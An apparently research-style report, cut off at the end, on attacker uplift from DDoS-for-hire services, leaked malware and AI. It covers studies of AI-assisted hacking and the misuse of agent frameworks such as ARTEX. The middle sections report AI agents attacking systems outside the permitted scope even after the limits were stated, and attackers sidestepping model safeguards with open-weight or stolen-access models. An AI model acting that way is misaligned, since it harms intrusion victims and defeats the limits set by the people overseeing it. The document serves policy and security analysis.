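The attacks are usually short and fairly weak. Vu and colleagues describe sessions of five to ten minutes, which can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server but often fail against major sites. Customers include teenagers who disrupt online exams at their schools and gamers who knock opponents offline. Few seem to take even basic steps to hide their identity. When police redirected seized booter sites to a page run by the researchers, only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy, which hides a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity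 network Tor. Most customers could probably not have launched an attack themselves, so the services give them a large uplift even though the attacks are weak.

Somebody has to keep the attack servers behind a booter's website running. Collier and colleagues, in slides presenting their study, describe this as tedious, low-status work that requires moderate technical skill, and suggest that police target the people who do it. Many booters leave this work to a larger booter and pass their customers' orders to it, so closing one supplier can disable several sites.

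### What police action did to attack numbers

Action against booters is easier to evaluate than most policing because researchers can count the attacks. Collier and colleagues ran decoy machines that booters tried to use to amplify their traffic, and the decoys recorded the intended victims. They also collected the running attack totals that booters advertise on their own sites. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and seasonal changes, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the number the model predicted and matched these periods to known events.

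Vu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used a similar model to study two waves of seizures in December 2022 and May 2023. Their two years of records came from two sets of decoys, NETSCOUT (a network company), and the booters themselves.

The last column of the table below shows each fall multiplied by its length. For example, a 30% fall over 13 weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping all of them for four weeks.

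| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Equivalent to stopping all attacks for | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
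| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 domains and arrests, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2 to 2.4 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | – | – | Vu and colleagues |

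The longest effect followed the closure of a marketplace, the booter section of HackForums. The forum's owner shut it and banned booter adverts after a phone call from an FBI agent, and customers then found it harder to find and compare services. Taking down Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, had a much briefer effect, and in the Netherlands attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

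The method probably overstates the effect of some of these events. The researchers began with unusual falls and then looked for explanations, so a fall with another cause could be wrongly credited to a police action at the time. By the study's estimates, attacks were already about 40% below the expected level in the eight weeks before the December 2018 seizures, so part of the later fall may have been a continuation of this. But the booters' own totals also dropped sharply when the sites closed. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found a temporary reduction, though a smaller one.

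Christmas may also explain part of the 2022 fall in attacks. Attacks had fallen significantly around the previous Christmas in two of the four sets of records, although there were no seizures then. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 fall as an upper bound on the effect of the police action.

In their data on the websites, 25 of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back. Customers were slower to follow, and the new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Total attacks still returned to normal within about six weeks, because the two largest booters had survived both waves of seizures and small new ones took up the demand. By their own figures, the two largest carried out more than half of all attacks.

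### Warning adverts

From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not appear. Attacks on the two countries had followed similar trends until then. During the campaign, the slope of the American trend rose from 5.3 to 6.8, while the British slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1. Attacks on Britain did not start growing again until August.

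This was not a randomised trial, and something else may have changed in Britain at the same time. Similar adverts later had mixed results in other European countries, according to Vu and colleagues. But the British result helps to separate newcomers from existing attackers, which isn't possible from attack counts alone. Adverts shown to people searching for a booter should mostly reach those who don't yet have one, so if the adverts stopped the growth in attacks, newcomers had probably been causing it.

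The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and police have since gone further. Around the time of the 2022 seizures, the NCA ran fake booter sites that told anyone who registered that the attacks were illegal. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months. The larger aim, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, was to make customers worry that the next booter they joined might belong to the police. HackForums users had often claimed that booters were legal, but Vu and colleagues found that this view had become much less common and that fear of arrest had grown.

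### What authorities can act on

A rental service needs operators, servers, and ways to advertise and take payment, and authorities can interfere with each. Payment has been a useful target. After PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Services also keep customer records. Databases seized from booters gave Europol details of more than three million accounts, and in April 2026 police used them in a campaign aimed at 75,000 users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

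Seizing a website is less effective when its operator stays free. Several administrators arrested in Poland in 2025 had run sites that American authorities had already seized, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 but was still operating in September 2026, when the department seized it again. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, cites an estimate that the service had more than 550,000 users. In April 2026, after nearly a decade of such operations, the Justice Department acknowledged in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that booters "have continued to proliferate".

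A leaked file has no operator to arrest and no customer list, and nobody can recall the copies. Authorities can still pursue the people who use it, but most of the remaining work falls to software makers and internet providers. Microsoft's patch protected computers against EternalBlue if it was installed, and internet providers could clean up or shield their customers' devices. Mirai's botnets shrank from about 300,000 devices to 100,000 by February 2017, and one Colombian provider's share fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some providers had intervened. Each remedy works against a particular flaw or group of devices, and programmers can then adapt the code to new ones, as Kaye did with home routers.

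Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017 and helped the FBI with other cases, but their code stayed in use. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that in early 2025 Mirai-based attacks were the third most common type of network-level denial-of-service attack recorded by the internet company Cloudflare. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* reports that operators of Mirai-based botnets sell access through chat apps, and names Aisuru and KimWolf among the variants. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the infrastructure behind those two botnets and two others, which together had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Seizing the servers and domains did not remove the code posted in 2016, which anyone can still use to build a replacement.

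## Experiments on hacking with AI help

Researchers usually measure how much AI helps people hack by giving volunteers capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, a player breaks into a practice system or solves a security puzzle, then proves it by submitting a hidden piece of text called the flag.

Meta ran an early study of this kind on its model Llama 3 405B, according to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). The 62 volunteers were all Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half technical staff without security expertise. Each worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the model as well. Because everyone got the model second, practice could explain part of any improvement, as in Gupta and colleagues' study. The volunteers also had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, where users type commands instead of clicking, and many complete beginners have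 never used one.

### RAND's trial of chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI. Some participants were novices, and the rest, whom RAND calls technical participants, included people with some background in cybersecurity. The models were among the best then available: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents.

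Novices and technical participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which involved moving around a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed.

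Each chain was a series of questions, and AI helped novices most with the first ones. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost on every question. If so, chatbots might lead more people to attempt attacks without greatly increasing the number who can finish a difficult one. But if few novices got far into the harder chains, the trial had little chance of detecting help with the later questions.

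Safeguards also reduced the help people got. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and the same models without them might have helped more.

### Why an 18-point difference can be due to chance

Suppose half of the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 8 completed the easiest chain without AI and 15 with it. These hypothetical numbers match the reported difference of 18 points.

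If AI made no difference to anyone, the same 23 people would have finished whichever group they were in, and chance alone would have put 15 of them in one group and 8 in the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this one would not qualify.

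The range of effects that fit the data is also wide. The usual approximate formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{39} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{39}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.20$$

AI's effect could therefore have been anywhere from a 2-point drop in the completion rate to a 38-point rise. The trial would have needed roughly 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 18 points.

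The number who finish without AI matters too. If nobody had finished without AI and 7 of the 39 had finished with it, the difference would again be 18 percentage points, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Showing that AI makes something possible is much easier than showing that it makes something fairly common a bit more common.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates. With groups of this size, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence either way on whether novices gained more than technical participants. It is stronger evidence about the harder chains, which almost no one could finish even with a chatbot.

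### The retest with AI agents

That result soon went out of date. Sperisen and colleagues, including several researchers from the trial, gave its challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent framework made for programming. They used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. As of April 2026, the agent could solve each challenge in under an hour, and all the attempts cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions and had to step in only when a process got stuck.

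The retest shows that the agent could do nearly all the work, but it did not test novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves and were better able than a beginner to notice that a process had stalled. A novice would also have had to install Claude Code, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that. There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a novice who had used agents to breach 14 companies.

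In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, so some of the retest's times and costs may be lower than they would have been on an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues warn defenders that if a company only partly repairs the damage from an intrusion, an agent might exploit what the intruder left behind.

The targets also had no defenders, so the retest is a better guide to neglected systems than to guarded networks, where security staff may also have AI help. Practice systems like these are also becoming too easy to reveal differences between the best models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network by December 2026.

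### Did the model or the agent make the difference?

RAND's later study used newer models and had them act as agents instead of answering questions. A university competition helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because people and agents had access to the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 of the 95 competitors, who had 24 hours to solve 17 newly written challenges. The participants could use an AI assistant built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agent frameworks, each running the same three models.

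The best agent, a proprietary framework with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, would have come fifth in the proprietary framework. A model of that generation could therefore do far more as an agent than RAND's participants managed with chatbots, although the challenges were different and the agents had up to three attempts at each one.

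The framework made a large difference. Two older frameworks designed for hacking competitions did much worse with the stronger models, partly because they restricted the model to fixed or unfamiliar tools. The better frameworks let the model install whatever it needed and work directly from the command line. But a good framework could not make up for a weak model, and the proprietary agent's score fell to 1,100 with Haiku 3.5.

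The agents may have beaten most human teams because an agent passes messages between the model and the computer faster than a person does and doesn't leave out details the model needs. Before the competition, most participants said they would want to understand the AI's code or commands before running them. But the chat logs show that they typically ran a command and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and almost never rejected a suggestion. An expert who read some of the logs thought the participants were just relaying messages.

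### How novices used the assistant

A novice working with a chatbot also has to decide what to ask and recognise when an answer isn't helping. Tang and colleagues found that people with little security expertise often got stuck on hard challenges, repeatedly trying variations of an approach that could not work. Some of the lowest-scoring teams kept pasting in the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded only 13% of the time, whereas people with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of their tasks overall. People with little AI experience made up just over half of the participants but received 91% of the logged refusals.

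Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among participants with little security expertise but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached middling or high scores. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges participants said they had solved with AI, so those with a lot of it had already practised hacking. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much skill with chatbots helps a complete beginner.

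Some beginners did well by using the assistant as a teacher. One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects kept asking it for explanations and applied them to later tasks. This participant solved several challenges, finished second among the players with no experience, and said afterwards that their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar experience with an agent framework. One of its two authors, an undergraduate with about six years' work experience in computing but none in hacking, used the framework on competition challenges over most of a year. The paper compares her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried some of the same challenges. The framework gave her an overview of the task and some structure, and she tried many strategies while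 spending little time on each. The paper reports no statistical test because one person can't represent novices in general. Her account is more useful for showing how an agent can help someone get started than for estimating how many beginners would succeed.

The university study didn't randomly assign anyone to work without the assistant, so it can't measure uplift. It does show how a novice can fail even with a capable model, which may help explain why RAND's participants got so little out of their chatbots.

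### Hack The Box's competition

Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The gap in challenges solved was widest when the comparison included the weakest teams, which seems consistent with RAND's higher estimates for novices. IT Brief New Zealand concluded from the competition that AI "hinders rookies", but that description fits only some of the speed figures.

The competition took place in November 2025 and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. The figures in the table below come from Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. A figure of 2 means that the AI teams solved challenges at twice the rate, or worked twice as fast.

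| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.8 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage in solve rate had to shrink near the top because the best human-only teams had little room to improve. One of them solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team (Pogorelec, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 2026).

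Much of the AI teams' advantage came from being more likely to solve at least one challenge. About 73% of them did, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Among the teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human-only teams solved 16%. Across all the teams that tried, the average solve rates were therefore about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. (Hack The Box reports 3.2 because it calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages them.) The 2.7-fold gap is the product of a 1.6-fold advantage in solving a first challenge and a 1.7-fold advantage in how many challenges the successful teams solved. The advantage in solving a first challenge resembles RAND's onboarding effect.

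However, groups that set up an agent for the event were probably more committed than many human-only teams, some of which may have tried one challenge and left. This could explain some of the gap, and perhaps a lot of it among the lowest-ranked teams.

The speed figures are less reliable. Hack The Box says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Its briefing still reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. The fourfold advantage among the top 5% may also depend on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is only six.

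A group's typical time can also rise when AI helps every team in it. Suppose a strong team solves a challenge in two hours without AI and a weak team never solves it. With AI, the strong team takes one hour and the weak team takes five. Both teams have improved, but the median time among teams that solved the challenge has risen from two hours to three because it now includes the weak team. The "slower" AI teams may therefore include some that would otherwise have failed. RAND's speed comparison has the same problem because it also covers only people who finished.

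The two studies also defined weakness differently. RAND sorted people by skill, while Hack The Box sorted teams by their rank in the competition. An unskilled team that got a lot of help from its agent would move up the ranking and stop counting as weak, while an equally unskilled team whose agent got stuck would stay at the bottom. The lowest-ranked AI teams would then include many that AI had helped least, even if novices on average gained more than experts.

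These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. Both studies are consistent with AI increasing completion more for weaker attackers, but RAND's estimate is too uncertain to establish this, and Hack The Box didn't assign teams at random. The claim that AI slows novices down has little support.

Stronger teams have also been more likely to use agents. In another Hack The Box competition, held in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts designated for agents, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The company says this association doesn't prove that agents caused the better results. Leading teams may have been quicker to try them.

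### A randomised trial with agents

A trial from November 2026 gives firmer evidence about agents, though only for people who already knew how to hack. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and paired them, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair used Claude Code running an open-weight model, while the other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, and had to find their own way from its public-facing part into three internal networks behind a firewall.

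Experts scored each weakness that a participant demonstrated, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for full control of a system. Participants averaged 66 points with AI and 27 without. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance, though the highest individual score belonged to someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal networks, compared with 3 of the 20 without. A small trial can detect this 50-point difference in percentages much more easily than RAND's 18-point difference.

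People with AI were also much more likely to attack systems outside the permitted area. Fifteen did so at least once, compared with two in the other group. The agent sometimes went beyond the limits on its own, even after a participant had stated them clearly. These limits wouldn't apply to a criminal, but needless activity on other machines could give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

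Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone for the same length of time. It scored 76 points, well above the average for experienced testers working without AI, but it never reached an internal network. It kept working on one public-facing application, while most of the successful human teams got in through another. In RAND's retest, an agent solved every challenge with very little supervision. The two studies used different models, and Yu and colleagues' simulated company network was more open-ended than RAND's set of separate challenges. Yu and colleagues report only one run of the agent alone, and another might have gone better.

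None of these studies randomly assigned novices to work with or without an agent. The unaided agent in Yu and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of what a novice might achieve by starting it and leaving it to work. The novice could find many weaknesses in the public-facing systems but might not get further. The testers who did get further often told the agent where to look next, which requires some judgment. Some of their help was simpler, as when one tester's agent reported that it had run out of options. The tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually broke into the internal network. Another tester, whose agent got stuck at a later point, accepted its assessment and stopped. A novice may be more likely to believe an agent that gives up, but telling it to continue takes persistence more than expertise.

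## Open-source AI attack frameworks

Attackers were already targeting real organisations with agent frameworks built for hacking by the time Yu and colleagues published their trial. The best known is ARTEX, which its author released for free in 2026 as a penetration testing tool. Criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it. Its author withdrew it in October, but many other people already had copies.

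### How ARTEX works

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one and gives it a target and a goal in ordinary language. It works with American models such as Claude and GPT and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, a notice to organisations dated 13 November 2026.

The framework then creates agents that specialise in different hacking tasks, as Cox (2026) explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. The external model reads what the agents have found and chooses what to try next. ARTEX turns that choice into commands, runs them and sends the results back to the model. This cycle can continue for hours with little human involvement. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the framework to its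 body and wheels.

ARTEX's users can let its agents make choices that Metasploit's users had to make themselves, such as which exploit and payload to use. ARTEX also stays useful longer than a collection of exploits, because someone with an old copy can connect it to a newer model and may get better results. One framework in Tang and colleagues' study did far better with a stronger model.

ARTEX relies on an outside model, so a company that hosts the model has some chance to notice misuse and close the account. But attackers can choose a model with weaker safeguards, or run an open-weight model privately. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators have analysed, which the FBI attributes to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. Some attackers use models without paying for them. Amazon found that groups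 linked to China stole credentials for AI services and used those services to search for more credentials (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

### Release and early misuse

A Chinese security engineer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI, although Greig gives August. Within ten weeks it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The engineer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within an agreed scope. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), its GitHub page had a stricter instruction not to use it on live websites or systems at all.

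Attackers were using ARTEX by August. From late September, at least nine South Korean banks were reported as targets or disclosed attacks themselves. Shinhan Bank said the attackers had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119. The FBI puts the total for South Korean financial institutions at about 67,000 people.

Another campaign went through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other organisations' computers. Attackers compromised customers of its cloud backup service, and the FBI says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, which are organisations' separate areas on a shared cloud service. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants. It is therefore safer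 to treat the figure as the number of tenants exposed than as the number broken into.

### What withdrawing ARTEX achieved

The author removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. In a statement there, the author denied any connection with the attacks and said ARTEX would become closed-source and the public version would get no more updates.

By then, the author could stop maintaining ARTEX but had no practical way to recall it, because other developers had made forks (copies they can change and publish themselves). *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) puts the number of forks in the hundreds. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering the code to anyone who wanted it. There is also a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

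Internet scans give a rough count of the copies running a month later. Users direct ARTEX from a web console, which many leave open to the internet. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos*, reports that the security company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles. The FBI gives a figure of more than 1,600 for early November, and expects the number of installations to be much higher because scans miss those behind firewalls.

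Both scans counted exposed consoles, not attackers. Some of the consoles may belong to penetration testers or to people who installed ARTEX out of curiosity, and one attacker can run several. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were running alongside other malicious tools. The rest could have belonged to attackers or non-attackers. Both scans came after the withdrawal, so they can't show whether it slowed the spread.

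The withdrawal may still have made ARTEX less convenient for novices. Anyone who wants it now has to choose between copies from strangers. At least one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's own machine, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). An experienced programmer could inspect the code before running it, but a novice probably couldn't and might not think to try.

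The commercial version could be easier to act against, since a seller has customers and takes payments, both of which police have used to disrupt booters. Acting against the seller would depend on cooperation from the seller's country and would not affect the free copies.

### CyberStrikeAI and Cairn

CyberStrikeAI, with over 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, was more popular on GitHub than ARTEX. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the project in late September and withdrew it in November because attackers were misusing it. ThreatBook warned people not to trust copies that appeared elsewhere. Independent copies were still available at the end of November.

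CyberStrikeAI's developers described it as a workspace that records each test and allows human oversight. Legitimate testers need such records to show a client what they did. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had also used the framework against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers were already inside the victims' networks when they started using CyberStrikeAI, which helped them take full control.

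Cairn is another free framework. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes Cairn and ARTEX as part of a new group of tools that help hackers breach corporate networks within hours. Google's threat researchers classify Cairn, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as frameworks that coordinate several agents. In late November, Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks using all three.

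Withdrawing one framework has a limited effect because so many similar tools are available. McCarthy and Ramati of the security company Wiz have also seen attackers use general-purpose frameworks and ones the attackers built themselves. An attacker who loses access to ARTEX can switch to another framework and keep the same AI model.

It is also hard to tell how many attacks involve ARTEX itself because, according to ABC News, people now use its name for the whole class of tools. In a second notice on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks and gives investigators some ways to distinguish it from other frameworks. The FBI adds that, since at least October, attackers have used such tools against targets including government and law enforcement.

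The FBI calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, but the FBI's notices concern models that anyone can rent or download. The December notice even applies "SI" to office software that reads emails and invoices. The FBI's use of the term therefore does not mean it has found that attackers have obtained a new and much more powerful kind of AI.

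### Familiar flaws, faster attacks

ARTEX mostly exploits old weaknesses. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that it "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on existing testing tools. Meyers and Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, told ABC News much the same. Ghandour (2026), in *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, gives forgotten passwords as an example of an old weakness, and argues that attackers can now find in an afternoon mistakes that organisations used to get away with for months.

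The FBI says some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Microsoft says ARTEX can do this in minutes. These figures are for fast, successful attacks, and a typical attempt may take longer or fail.

In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes for about €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). At that price, an attacker could make 500 attempts for €1,000. If only 2% of the targets had a server as weak as the one in the test, the attacker would break into ten of them. Few people would spend a day on each of 500 organisations to find those ten. This calculation is only illustrative, because failed attempts might cost more than €2 and many would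 trigger alarms. But it shows how a tool with no new techniques can still lead to many more break-ins.

Attempts that take little effort also put neglected systems at greater risk. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in systems such as supplier portals and old services, which get less attention from security staff than an organisation's main applications. An attacker without such a tool might not have checked them all.

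McCarthy and Ramati give an example of this scale. Between late October and mid-November, they linked one campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator's agents tried many ways to break in at once. At least one worked, and the agents then gained administrator-level control of a group of a victim's cloud machines.

The attacks are easy to notice in principle, because ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default and sends many varied requests in a short time. Wiz's existing detection rules picked up much of the campaign. But an alert is only useful if the response comes before the agents reach their goal. The FBI warns that defenders may have little time, so it recommends that organisations automate some responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and have staff review them afterwards.

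Reported attacks grew quickly in November. McCarthy and Ramati counted 20 more related incidents in about three weeks, and requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled. Publicity may explain some of the increase in reported incidents, since companies that had read about ARTEX would be more likely to look for signs of an agent. It is harder to attribute the extra requests for help to publicity, although worried companies may also call sooner.

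### Who has used ARTEX?

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Meyers told ABC News that would-be hackers now "only need the intent to be successful", and Valadon said that even his grandmother could use ARTEX. The original interface was in Chinese, but other developers have since published versions in other languages. Italy's cybersecurity agency said more cautiously that even attackers "with little structure" could now be very effective, a phrase that could describe a skilled person working alone.

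There is good reason to think that ARTEX is easy to use, but claims about what a novice could do with it don't show that novices have done it. Security companies also benefit when customers believe that anyone can carry out such attacks, because they sell protection against them.

Most of the users investigators have identified were not novices. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups, including Storm-3358. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) covers Storm-3358's attacks on that sector. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) adds another group. The table below also includes the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks. Companies use their own names for groups, so some rows may overlap.

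| User | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon | Chinese state-backed groups | Greig |
| Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet | North Korean state-backed groups | Bureau of AI |
| Storm-0940 | Group aligned with the Chinese state | McCarthy and Ramati |
| Storm-3358 | Financially motivated group | Microsoft |
| VAPOR PANDA | Espionage group | CrowdStrike |
| Suspect in the South Korean bank attacks | Probably one person, seeking money | Claims Journal |

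Salt Typhoon could hack without ARTEX. American agencies believe that it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, two years before ARTEX came out. Microsoft says that the six groups on its list used the framework "to accelerate their existing workflows". Rodriguez and colleagues call this kind of help throughput uplift, and it provides little evidence about capability uplift for newcomers.

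Reported breaches of American government agencies also point to experienced attackers. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that officials have tied ARTEX to breaches at both agencies. An Atlantic Council fellow quoted in the article says that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. If so, the earliest known users of a framework may be more skilled than later users.

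The South Korean case comes closest to the FBI's description. CrowdStrike examined records of the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools and concluded that the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX and Claude Code. But CrowdStrike can't confirm that this person carried out the attacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

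The records give mixed evidence about the attacker's skill. The attacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data, which suggests little experience of that trade. But they also asked it to write a CV for a security researcher, which suggests some training, unless the CV was exaggerated. Meyers said the case was significant because AI had let one person attack many organisations in a very short time. That would be true whether the person was a novice or an expert.

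Many ARTEX operators left their consoles open to the internet, often with the default password. This is not strong evidence of inexperience either. McCarthy and Ramati point out that ARTEX exposed its console by default, and a skilled attacker in a hurry might not bother to close it, just as they might not bother to change the default settings in the leaked LockBit builder.

The identified users are also a biased sample. Investigators spend most of their time on large victims and groups they already follow, so they are unlikely to identify a beginner who tries ARTEX on a small business. Fadilpašić describes a novice who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, which are general-purpose agents, and a framework built for hacking should need no more skill. The FBI's claim is plausible, but the public evidence on ARTEX is much stronger for people who could already hack.

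Records that attackers carelessly expose may provide better evidence. Wiz obtained one operator's leaked logs, and CrowdStrike had its suspect's AI sessions. Such records can show whether a person told the agents where to look next or only gave them a target and waited. Investigators could learn almost nothing about what an attacker knew from a SATAN scan or a cookie stolen with Firesheep.

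## AI in recorded intrusions

Investigators can rarely read an attacker's conversations with an AI model, but the company that hosts the model can. Anthropic and Google ban accounts they catch helping with attacks, and both publish some of what they find. These published findings show what people asked a model to do, but only a few cases include good evidence of what those people could have done without it.

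### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

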